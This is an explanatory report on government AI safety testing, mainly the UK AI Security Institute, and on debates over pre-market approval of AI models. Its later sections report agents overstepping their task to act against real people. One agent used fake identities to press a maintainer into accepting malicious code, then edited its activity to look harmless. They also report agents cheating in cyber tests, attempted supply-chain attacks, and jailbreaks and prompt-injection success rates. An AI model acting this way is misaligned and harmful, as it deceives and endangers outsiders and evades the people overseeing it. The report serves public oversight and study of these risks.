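# Government AI safety testing and pre-market approval of AI products

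## What testing bodies and approval regimes can do

In government AI safety testing, public organisations examine advanced AI models, often before customers can use them. A testing body is a government organisation that evaluates AI models and researches their risks, whether or not it has legal powers over the models' developers. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, such as breaking into a computer network, or of how well its safeguards work. Safeguards are the refusal training, filters and account controls that developers add to stop harmful use. Testing bodies concentrate on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, from developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

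The British government created the first of these bodies. It set up a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023 and turned it into the AI Safety Institute (AISI) after hosting a summit at Bletchley Park that November, according to the OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026). Rachovitsa's *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) lists seven more institutes, in the United States, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, France and India. An international network has linked the institutes since 2024, although the United States did not take part in its second and third joint testing exercises. AISI became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and its American counterpart in the Commerce Department, CAISI, has changed its name twice. In November 2026 New York launched the first testing programme run by an American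 state. The programme can study only what companies disclose publicly, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*. All Tech Is Human's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* notes that AI safety institutes generally have no direct regulatory power.

Throughout the autumn of 2026, governments and companies argued over whether testing can keep an unsafe product off the market without a legal power to refuse approval. In September the heads of the largest American AI companies signed an accord with President Trump that relies mainly on voluntary measures, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). The same month OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory rules, including mandatory evaluations before a model is deployed, as Stanciuc reported in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before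 it adjourns* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in November and proposed that government should be able to block training or deployment when a model's abilities outrun its protections. He argued that a single company backing out of its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). AISI said in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it does not wish to mandate requirements for developers.

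### Who has to prove what

Under a voluntary agreement, a developer gives a testing body access to a model, though the law doesn't require it. Access before release is called pre-deployment access. The tester can report a danger, and the developer decides what to do about it.

Under pre-market approval, nobody may sell or release a product until a public authority has reviewed the evidence and approved it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies this rule to the riskiest class of medical devices. According to the FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)*, the applicant must supply enough valid scientific evidence to show that the device is safe and effective for its intended use, and a weak or incomplete application can be delayed or denied.

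Under self-certification, the maker declares that its product meets the legal standard, and government checks and penalties come afterwards. American law requires car manufacturers to certify compliance this way, according to an official notice from NHTSA (2020), the federal road-safety agency. The agency tests a random selection of new vehicles. It does not approve vehicles before manufacture, but it may order a recall of those that violate its standards, according to the Congressional Research Service (2021). Recall power is the authority to restrict or withdraw a product already on the market.

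The European Union uses conformity assessment, a procedure for showing that a product meets legal requirements. For some products, the maker carries it out alone, which is close to self-certification. For others, an outside body must first examine the product or the maker's quality system, which is closer to approval.

| Arrangement | Who produces the evidence | Who judges it | What happens if it is missing or bad |
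|---|---|---|---|
| Testing under a voluntary agreement | The testing body, using access that the developer chooses to give | The testing body, then the developer | The developer may release anyway |
| Mandatory testing without a veto | The testing body, using access that the developer must give | The testing body, then the developer | The developer may release anyway, once it has given access |
| Pre-market approval | The maker | A public authority | No sale |
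| Self-certification | The maker | The maker, with government spot checks later | No lawful sale without a declaration; penalties or a recall if the declaration proves false |
| Conformity assessment | The maker, sometimes with an outside body | The maker or the outside body, depending on the product | No lawful sale; authorities can also act later |
| Recall power | Usually the authority, from tests, complaints and incident reports | The authority | Without evidence the product stays on sale; with evidence of danger the authority can withdraw it |

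Approval and recall regimes differ most when nobody knows whether a product is safe. Approval keeps the product off the market until somebody finds out, while recall leaves it on sale as the authority builds a case. That delay is tolerable for a faulty door latch but less so for an AI model whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) anyone can download and keep.

Mandatory testing without a veto may be weaker than it looks. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) examines a framework in which CAISI must evaluate models before release but cannot block them, and a developer may release a model if CAISI misses a deadline. The requirement then has force only to the extent that CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release.

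### Model, product and agent

A test of a model, a product or an agent is weak evidence about the other two. A model is the trained system itself. A product offers that model to customers for a particular purpose, with an interface and safeguards. An agent is a model with tools, such as a web browser or the ability to run code, that works through many steps on its own.

A safety test of a bare model can overstate the danger of the public product and understate the danger of a well-equipped agent, as AISI's December 2026 cyber test shows. Two OpenAI models took over a hardened simulated company network in every completed run, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). The testers had switched off the models' safeguards, so the result measures ability but doesn't show what an ordinary customer could get the public product to do. But AISI noted that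 better supporting software, a bigger budget or a human steering the agent could have improved the performance.

Products raise a different difficulty because many of them run on another company's model. Legal 500's *What Investors Should Be Asking Before They Fund An AI-Enabled Medtech Company* (2026) warns buyers of medical AI firms that the supplier may retrain, replace or withdraw that model, and that each change can affect performance. It is unclear whether a product's approval would still hold after such a change. Under device law, regulators can at least judge a product's safety against its intended use. A general-purpose model has no single use, so an authority that wanted to approve one would first have to decide which uses and misuses to assess.

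For agents, regulators are looking at how much the system does unaided. FDA (2026) opened a consultation in August on medical devices that use generative AI, covering evaluation before sale and monitoring afterwards. The scheme under discussion would sort devices by how independently they act and how serious an error would be, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). The Chamber supports the approach but wants it refined. Test methods also have to change, because single-prompt tests miss cases where a model refuses a harmful request but complies after the user reframes it over a long conversation, as Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* explains.

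### How a test without a veto can change a release

The simplest route is for the developer to fix the fault. A developer has its own reasons to close a hole in its filters, and the repair may take little work. It has much less reason to act when the problem is a dangerous ability that also makes the model valuable, such as skill at finding software flaws.

Published test results can prompt people other than the developer to act. After AISI's December test, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to revisit their risk assessments. That may well reduce the damage an attacker can do, though it puts no duty on the company that makes the model. Buyers can put more direct pressure on developers if they have results to compare. In December 2026 Gray Swan, a private testing company, published a tracker in which attackers' hidden instructions compromised models at rates ranging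 from 2.3% to 94.3%, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. A business choosing an agent to read its email has good reason to care about that rate, but little reason to pay extra for a model that refuses to help with a biological weapon, since the victims would be strangers.

Governments can also pressure developers without a statute that covers the case. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that by July 2026 the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Such pressure can take effect quickly, but it gives developers no published standard to meet and lasts only as long as officials choose to apply it.

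Under laws written for other purposes, a published test result could also help an injured person show in court that a developer knew of a danger. Governments may have stronger powers too. Earlier in 2026, the United States blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

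### Access, detection and response

For a test to stop an unsafe release, the tester has to get the model in time, the test has to reveal the danger, and the finding has to change what the developer releases. Each step depends on the one before it, so the probabilities multiply:

chance of stopping an unsafe release = access × detection × response

Access is the probability that the testing body gets to examine an unsafe model before release. Detection is the probability that its tests then reveal the danger. Response is the probability that, once the danger is known, the developer repairs the model or holds it back. Multiplying the three gives the probability that testing leads the developer to repair or hold back an unsafe model, so if any one of them is zero, the result is zero.

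A testing body can be denied access to a model for reasons unrelated to the quality of its work. Anthropic did not give AISI its Claude Mythos 5.1 model, and in September 2026 the White House reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from the institute until American authorities had tested them. AISI had nonetheless tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, according to a letter from the institute's director to a parliamentary committee, quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

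The next table uses invented figures to show how the factors combine, on the assumption that approval guarantees access and a refusal always holds.

| Illustrative regime | Access | Detection | Response | Chance of stopping an unsafe release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| Approval with the same tests | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Voluntary testing with better tests | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.43 |

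Better tests nearly double the share of unsafe releases that voluntary testing stops, bringing it close to the share that approval stops with mediocre tests. Further improvements cannot raise it much more. Even with perfect detection, voluntary testing would stop only 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 of unsafe releases, because the tester never sees some models and developers do not act on some warnings. Approval with a detection rate of 0.5 still passes half of all unsafe models, and customers may rely on the official approval those models receive.

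The opposite error is a false alarm, which holds back a safe product. Suppose developers produce 20 models, of which 18 are safe, and the tests wrongly flag 10% of the safe ones. Approval holds back 18 × 0.1 = 1.8 safe models on average. Voluntary testing holds back about 0.9 (18 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.6), since some safe models never reach the tester and some developers ignore the warning. Of the two unsafe models, approval stops 1.0 on average and voluntary testing 0.48. Both systems therefore hold back 1.8 safe models for each unsafe one they stop. Legal power holds back more models of both kinds, but only a better test improves the ratio. If detection rises to 0.9 and the false-alarm rate stays the same, the ratio falls to one safe model for each unsafe one.

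This treats safe and unsafe models alike at the first and last steps. At the first step, that may overstate the value of voluntary testing, because a developer that expects a bad result has the most reason to withhold its model, so testers may have the least access to unsafe models. At the last step, it may understate the value, because a developer that knows its model well may be able to tell a real warning from a mistaken one and act only on the real one.

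AI systems can cause harm before they are released. In July 2026 an agent running on OpenAI models breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal OpenAI evaluation that involved an unreleased model, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). AISI, a government testing body, paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after agents with internet access took action against real people, an incident that its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) revisits. No decision about release, voluntary or compulsory, would have come early enough to prevent either event.

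The sums also hold detection at 0.5 when approval replaces voluntary testing, a figure that is probably too low for approval. A company that cannot sell without convincing evidence will pay for studies it would otherwise skip, as makers of high-risk medical devices do when they submit clinical investigations to the FDA. The authority would then have more evidence than a testing body working with a few weeks of access. It is hard to guess how much more, because the company also has a strong motive to choose studies its product is likely to pass.

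## The UK AI Security Institute, which tests by agreement

The British government founded AISI to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. The government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) lists three functions for it: evaluating advanced AI systems, doing basic research on AI safety, and passing information between companies, governments and the public. Ministers wanted their own testers because outsiders could not verify the tests that AI companies ran on their own systems. Some tests also depend on national security secrets, which only a government can use.

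In the same paper, the government said that AISI is not a regulator and does not decide what the government will regulate. AISI also does not declare any AI system safe and is not responsible for release decisions. The government acknowledged that evaluations might not reveal all of a model's abilities or prove that its safeguards work. It hoped that testing would at least give early warning of the worst risks and help companies and ministers make better decisions.

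### Staff, money and a narrower agenda

In June 2023 the department responsible for AI policy employed one AI researcher, according to the *Fourth progress report* (2024) of the AI Security Institute (AISI). Within a year AISI had more than 30. It now reports more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year in funding and priority access to public computing resources worth over £1.5 billion. It is also distributing more than £15 million in grants to outside researchers. The annual budget of the American centre, CAISI, is about one-eighth of AISI's, according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

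AISI still competes for staff with much richer employers. Apart from senior leaders, its staff earn at most £145,000 a year, and many gave up multimillion-dollar pay packages at AI companies to join, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprinted New York Times profile.

AISI's researchers measure how much models can help with cyberattacks and how well safeguards prevent misuse. They also study whether models behave as their makers intend, and how people could keep control of one that does not. Other teams study how well models can copy themselves or carry out AI research alone, how they influence people's opinions, and how society could withstand the harm models cause. In May 2024 AISI released Inspect, its software for running evaluations, free for anyone to use. Outside researchers can therefore build on the institute's methods even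 without access to unreleased models.

The institute's agenda has narrowed since its founding, in keeping with its name change from "Safety" to "Security". The government's original priorities included privacy harms, biased outputs and systemic discrimination. AISI no longer lists any of these among its research areas, although its work on manipulation continues. A recruitment tool that discriminates against some applicants would therefore be mainly a matter for regulators. That fits the government's general policy, described in *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), a written answer to Parliament, of regulating the vast majority of AI systems at the point of use. Kanishka Narayan was then a junior technology minister and has since joined the cabinet as minister for AI.

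### Which developers have given access

Around the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic promised to let AISI test their latest models before release. By May 2024, three of the four major developers had failed to provide the access AISI requested, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024), which drew on press reports. The Ada Lovelace Institute is a British research organisation that studies how data and AI affect society. But that same month, AISI reported real engagement from the leading companies and said it had tested a frontier model, which it did not name, before deployment.

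Access had improved considerably by 2026. In April Narayan told Parliament that AISI had tested more than 30 models from leading companies. AISI tests models both before and after launch, so the total does not show how many it tested early enough to affect a release. That month Anthropic also gave AISI access to Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability, making it the only government body outside the United States to receive the model. Narayan told Parliament on 8 July that AISI had pre-deployment access to recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

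His list left out Meta and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In January, after Google DeepMind let AISI test Gemini 3 before release, an MP had asked about both companies, along with OpenAI and Anthropic. Narayan (2026) replied, in an earlier answer also titled *Artificial Intelligence*, that the government does not give a running commentary on which models it tests. Without a full list of requests, refusals and tests, nobody outside government can work out what share of frontier releases AISI sees beforehand.

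The arrangement failed for a time in September 2026. On 1 September, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 to approved partners only and, for the first time, left AISI out of pre-release testing of one of its models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Anthropic told the institute that no organisation outside the United States had access. Later that month, reports emerged that the White House wanted American authorities to test new models first. Mint reported that a senior American official called this the policy for every new frontier model.

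The White House had reversed its decision by 11 October (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). Narayan announced the next day that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. In a speech covered by The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, he said ministers had spent weeks negotiating with the American government and the developers to keep pre-release access. He did not name every model under test, so it is unclear whether they included Mythos 5.1. According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, Narayan expressed confidence in the new arrangement but conceded that a country reliant on someone else's technology has to be realistic about how permanent any outcome is.

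The September episode complicates the case for a British law on access. Such a law could require a reluctant company to hand over a model, but if the American government had asked the company not to, the company would have to disobey one of the two governments or stay out of the British market.

### What the testers can see and publish

In 2024 AISI's access usually consisted of sending prompts to a model through a programming interface and reading the replies, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute. The developer kept the weights, and AISI could not examine the training data. The Ada Lovelace Institute considered the lack of access to training data a serious gap, because it is hard to predict a model's dangerous abilities, or to judge whether the developer could have prevented them, without knowing what the model learned from.

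AISI can now examine models more deeply in at least one respect. In July 2026, it tested agents' hacking ability with the developers' cyber filters switched off, according to eWeek.

Accounts differ on what companies tell the AI Security Institute about training. The institute describes privileged access to companies' "development approaches", while The Star reports that the institute's researchers receive no information about how the top models are trained and created. Both may be accurate if companies discuss their methods in general terms but withhold the details and data.

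No British law guarantees AISI a minimum amount of time to test a model. In the spring of 2026, its red team, the staff who attack models to find weaknesses, needed only about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. That result proved the model had a weakness, but a short test that finds nothing is much less conclusive, because the testers may have run out of time.

AISI publishes some of its research and shares much of the rest only with certain government agencies and companies. Some secrecy is sensible, since a working method for extracting a weapon recipe would be as useful to an attacker as to a developer. But secrecy also prevents Parliament and the public from seeing how often AISI reported a serious problem or what the company then did. Companies can also restrict what outside evaluators disclose. In November Liam Byrne, an MP who chairs the House of Commons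 business committee, complained to the prime minister that Anthropic had redacted much of one evaluator's published evidence, according to the transcript published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026).

### The case for approval powers

The Ada Lovelace Institute argued in 2024 that testing is only meaningful when a law lets regulators refuse approval. Its researchers had interviewed dozens of people who work on AI evaluation, as well as experts on safety in industries such as pharmaceuticals.

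The argument is first that a developer can train a model on the questions testers will use, or choose tests the model is likely to pass. Small changes after testing can alter a model's behaviour and even undo its safety features, so AISI might test one version while the public gets another. Even an honest test of the released version reveals little about the products built on the model, because their uses are much harder to foresee than those of a medicine.

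The Ada Lovelace Institute believes voluntary testing makes these problems worse. Companies can withhold a model or offer only shallow access. They also influence which tests exist. Many of the evaluators interviewed thought current practice suited companies better than the public. Commercial pressure inside the big technology firms favours tests of performance and of faults that could embarrass the company over tests for wider social harm.

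AISI can't correct any of this, because it has no power to block a release or require more tests or stronger safeguards beforehand. The Ada Lovelace Institute compared the arrangement to letting a drug company alone set the standards for testing its new drugs, with a regulator that can't reject a drug.

The Ada Lovelace Institute called for laws that would compel companies to hand over models, training data and documentation, and would let AISI and other regulators block releases or take products off the market. Britain could make this access a condition of doing business with its nearly 70 million people. The institute said established safety regulators typically cost more than £100 million a year to run, well above AISI's current budget, and suggested that fees or levies on the industry might be needed.

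The weaknesses of the tests also affect this proposal. If developers can game the tests, and if results for a model reveal little about the products built on it, an authority with a veto will approve dangerous systems too. The Ada Lovelace Institute answers that the veto would improve the tests, because a regulator that can refuse approval can insist on better evidence. That seems right where the regulator knows what evidence to ask for, but for AI it often doesn't. In August 2025 the Ada Lovelace Institute put forward five questions for the government to consider in drafting an AI bill, including who decides what "safe AI" means and how the government could know whether a system is safe to deploy, according to MLex's *UK AI bill must address who defines AI safety, think tank says* (2025).

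In July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute proposed a dedicated regulator that could compel access for testing, set conditions for public release and intervene when somebody identifies harm. The group praised AISI's technical capacity but found a gap between identifying risks and preventing them, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). Conditions would give the regulator options between approval and refusal, such as letting a company sell a model to vetted security firms but not to the general public. In 2024, the Ada Lovelace Institute had instead wanted AISI itself to have the power to block releases.

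### Trust, repairs and delay

Defenders of voluntary testing argue that companies are more open with a body that can't punish them. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, said "trusted relationships" with developers let the institute test models that represent large jumps in capability. A company may disclose less to both AISI and a regulator if it expects the regulator to use its disclosures against it.

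Oli Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, takes this objection seriously but thinks Parliament can address it by keeping AISI separate from the regulator, with strict limits on what they share. AISI already withholds confidential information from the competition and communications regulators. Ritchie is more worried that voluntary cooperation will fail when models become more dangerous. Companies now get a useful testing service for free. But a company that learns of a serious danger from AISI and releases the model anyway could face a negligence claim, which gives it a reason to avoid finding out.

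The best evidence for the voluntary approach is that developers act on the results. Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, told the New York Times that companies try to fix the weaknesses his team reports and then tell the team what they have done. Testing can therefore be useful even without the power to block a release. But AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, so years of repairs have not yet produced a model that withstands its attacks.

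Davies described stronger safeguards, which demand a much smaller sacrifice from a company than delaying or cancelling a release. The best-known case of a company holding back a model in 2026 was Anthropic's decision in April not to make Mythos public, which it announced six days before AISI published its findings. The British government had no formal say in who received the model, as Ritchie points out, and could not have changed the plan if it had disagreed.

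Approval could also slow the arrival of useful products. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, compares release dates with those in the United States. Developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU. British users never had to wait for the highest-ranked model at the time, but EU users waited 71 days for the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. Neither government required approval of each new model, so some products arrive late in Britain even without an approval process, and these figures are of little use for estimating how long one would take.

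Most of the leading developers are American or Chinese, which limits what a British refusal could achieve. Britain could keep a model off its own market, but a pandemic started abroad with the same model would still reach Britain. Ritchie accepts this for the most severe international risks, but he argues that national rules work better against other harms, such as a chatbot that can easily be prompted into sexual conversations with a child.

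### The government's position on legislation

In its 2024 manifesto, Labour promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. Two years later, neither Keir Starmer's government nor that of his successor, Andy Burnham, had introduced the expected bill, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. In July 2026, Narayan said that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach.

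After AI agents broke out of test environments that summer, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to ask Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Three days later Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told Parliament that existing security practices and thorough monitoring would almost certainly have prevented the incidents. He listed new spending, security guidance and a bill on the cyber defences of critical services, but no law on frontier models. On 23 September Narayan (2026) wrote to Byrne that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

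He sounded less interested at Labour's party conference, where he said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). Narayan argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, meaning AI that could surpass human control, because copyright law makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model there and the country lacks the necessary infrastructure. John Buyers, a lawyer who specialises in AI, told Tech Policy Press that the minister was overstating the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a civil lawsuit from the owners, but that is not a ban. A restriction on training in Britain also would not affect models that American companies train at home and sell to British customers.

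On 18 November Byrne's committee called for legislation. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) says that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will get new models before release, or that anyone will act when AISI and a company disagree about safety. Developers had assured the MPs that they would not release unsafe models, but the committee found that each company sets its own safety threshold and judges whether its models meet it.

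The MPs asked for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a regulator separate from AISI. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, the regulator would be able to pause risky training, delay or prohibit a release, and suspend a service already in use. Ministers would decide how much risk society should accept, AISI would supply the technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the rules. Developers would also need a new assessment after any material change to a system, which addresses the Ada Lovelace Institute's worry that developers could test one version and release another.

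Burnham gave his own answer to MPs on 30 November. He quoted a letter from AISI's directors, who believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI abilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them. Burnham set out four principles: human control at every level, openness about risks, independent verification of developers' safety work, and AI that serves the public good. He suggested that the independent experts might work inside the companies.

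Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The announcement did not include a bill on frontier models. The Budget had added £500 million for projects including frontier AI testing, cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. The government also said it would pass its bill on the cyber defences of essential services, which would require organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours.

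Burnham is seeking an international agreement on the rules for AI itself. Britain will lead the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and he wants its members to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety at a summit that November. AISI is to publish proposed international standards before the group's next meeting, in Miami. The Associated Press reported that President Trump has dismissed the idea of international guardrails. Without American participation, the compact would not bind the government with the most direct authority over OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

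## What government tests found and missed in 2026

Government testers do much the same work whether or not they can refuse approval, and AISI's cyber evaluations are the best-documented example.

Testers begin with a risk, such as a model helping criminals take over a company's computer network, and build tasks to represent it. AISI started in 2023 with questions in a chat window, then moved on to capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a small system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Ghanem explained in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (2025) that these challenges are simpler than a real attack and largely leave out the monitoring that defenders do. AISI therefore also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of many machines that an attacker has to work through step by step.

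The testers next need access to the model, which AISI gets only if the developer agrees. They decide whether to leave its safeguards on, and they give it tools and a computing budget, usually counted in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. AISI found that raising the usual limits on computing changed how capable agents appeared, which tasks they could solve and how fast the field seemed to be advancing.

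AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. An agent succeeds in these tests by capturing a target, so a tester who counts only successes may credit a model with a skill it never used. Someone therefore has to read the record of each run. AISI then reports its findings to the developer and to government, and publishes some of them.

A test with the safeguards off is a capability test, which measures what the model can do, while a test with them on can be a safeguard test, which measures whether an attacker can get the public product to misbehave. In July 2025 CAISI attacked ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. Its testers found two previously unknown security flaws and built an attack that worked about half the time, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). A company can patch flaws like these far more easily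 than it can remove a model's skill at hacking.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Anthropic's decision to limit it

In April 2026 AISI tested the capabilities of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had declined to make public. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded on 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The harder test was The Last Ones, a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to capture. AISI estimates that this would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to capture the network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

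The model failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system. It got stuck among the ordinary office computers, so the failure reveals little about how it would handle industrial equipment. Its success on The Last Ones is also limited evidence, because that range had no active defenders and did not penalise actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had a way in, and that nobody could yet say how it would perform against good defences.

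These findings may have helped persuade Anthropic to limit the release. AISI published them only after the announcement, on 13 April, but it may have shared results privately before then. The law firm Stephenson Harwood says AISI had early access. In the model's system card, a developer's public document on a model's abilities and risks, Anthropic wrote that it had given the model to outside groups, including government organisations, and had used their results in its overall risk assessment.

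Anthropic, however, cited its own testing when it explained the decision. The model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help, and "based on these findings" the company chose a small group of partners who would use it for defence. Anthropic had been using an early version internally since 24 February. It never formally planned to make this version generally available, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026), and feedback from the few early users supported that position. AISI's work may have added to Anthropic's confidence, but no public evidence shows that it changed the decision.

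OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon produced almost the same results as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. It passed 71.4% of AISI's expert-level tasks, against 68.6% for Mythos Preview, and succeeded at The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Mythos Preview had succeeded in 3 of 10, a difference that could easily be luck. Yet the companies handled the two launches differently, and sceptics cited this as a sign that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger, as Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes. Similar evidence led to different decisions because each company set its own standard, whereas an approval authority could have held both models to the same one.

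### Zero Energy, a hardened network

AISI said in April that undefended ranges would soon be too easy to distinguish between the best models. It spent five months building a harder one, Zero Energy, with the American security company SpecterOps. The range simulates a firm doing sensitive commercial research, with separate corporate, management and research systems and automated protection on its machines. The range's builders planted no weakness for the model to find. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and found no complete route to the target, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

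OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts. Engadget reported that the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, while a typical run took about 15 hours and cost $168. The older GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed but took a median of 42.6 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from July, never succeeded. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

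The set-up was easier than AISI had intended. A misconfigured router, which AISI's own review had missed, let the models reach protected internal services from the start, though they had no passwords. The network also had no human security team, and the testers had turned off an important Windows protection because it didn't work well with their simulation. Zero Energy had no cloud services, which most real companies rely on. Peter Haigh of the NCSC cautioned that the test does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team, according to Help Net Security. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own.

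AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. OpenAI released the model in mid-November, and AISI published its results on 1 December, after the release. AISI had gained access in time and detected the risk, at least for this one ability. OpenAI had already placed both Astra models in the critical category for cyber risk under its own safety framework, so the result probably did not surprise the company. It relied on safeguards to make the public version acceptable, but AISI's test did not include them.

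### Agents that acted against real people

In July AISI ran a routine exercise to compare an existing cyber range with a new one. It tested seven models over 122 runs. It turned off the developers' cyber filters and gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions outside the scope of the test, aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

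In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It used fake identities it had created to press the project's maintainer, the person who approves changes, to accept the code. The maintainer refused. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Another agent left public messages offering to cooperate with agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented harm.

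AISI's own choices contributed to the behaviour. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, an error in the instructions made the task seem impossible within the rules, although other agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed. The behaviour began on 25 July, but AISI noticed it only on 28 July, when a general security monitor flagged unusual traffic. AISI then stopped the runs within about an hour. It doesn't know when the agents realised they were dealing with real people, or whether they would behave this way outside a test.

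This was arguably AISI's most important discovery of the year, and AISI made it by accident. The exercise measured hacking skill, not whether an agent stays within its instructions. Anthropic had already released Mythos 5 in June. If an approval authority had run the same cyber test before release with the internet off, it could not have seen agents deceive people outside the test.

A short test can easily miss this sort of behaviour. Mythos 5 overstepped in 9 of its 43 runs, about one in five, so ten runs would probably have revealed it. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in only 1 of 35. If that is its true rate and each run is independent, the chance of seeing nothing in ten runs is (34/35)¹⁰, or about 75%. The real runs weren't fully independent, because some agents used what others had left behind, but a tester with a few days of access could still easily miss behaviour this rare.

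AISI then designed a test for the problem. In simulations run before the model's release, GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks on the software supply chain (the shared code that other programs rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models had. OpenAI still launched the model in September and included the finding in its system card, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

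OpenAI could cite evidence in Astra's favor from a simulation of 54,218 tasks, in which Astra produced 34 of the more serious warnings about misconduct, compared with 73 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra looked better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this broad test but worse on a narrow test for a severe kind of harm. An authority with a veto would have had to decide which result mattered more. It could reasonably have approved Astra too, but it would have had to defend that decision instead of OpenAI having to do so.

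### Covert tests of chatbots on sale

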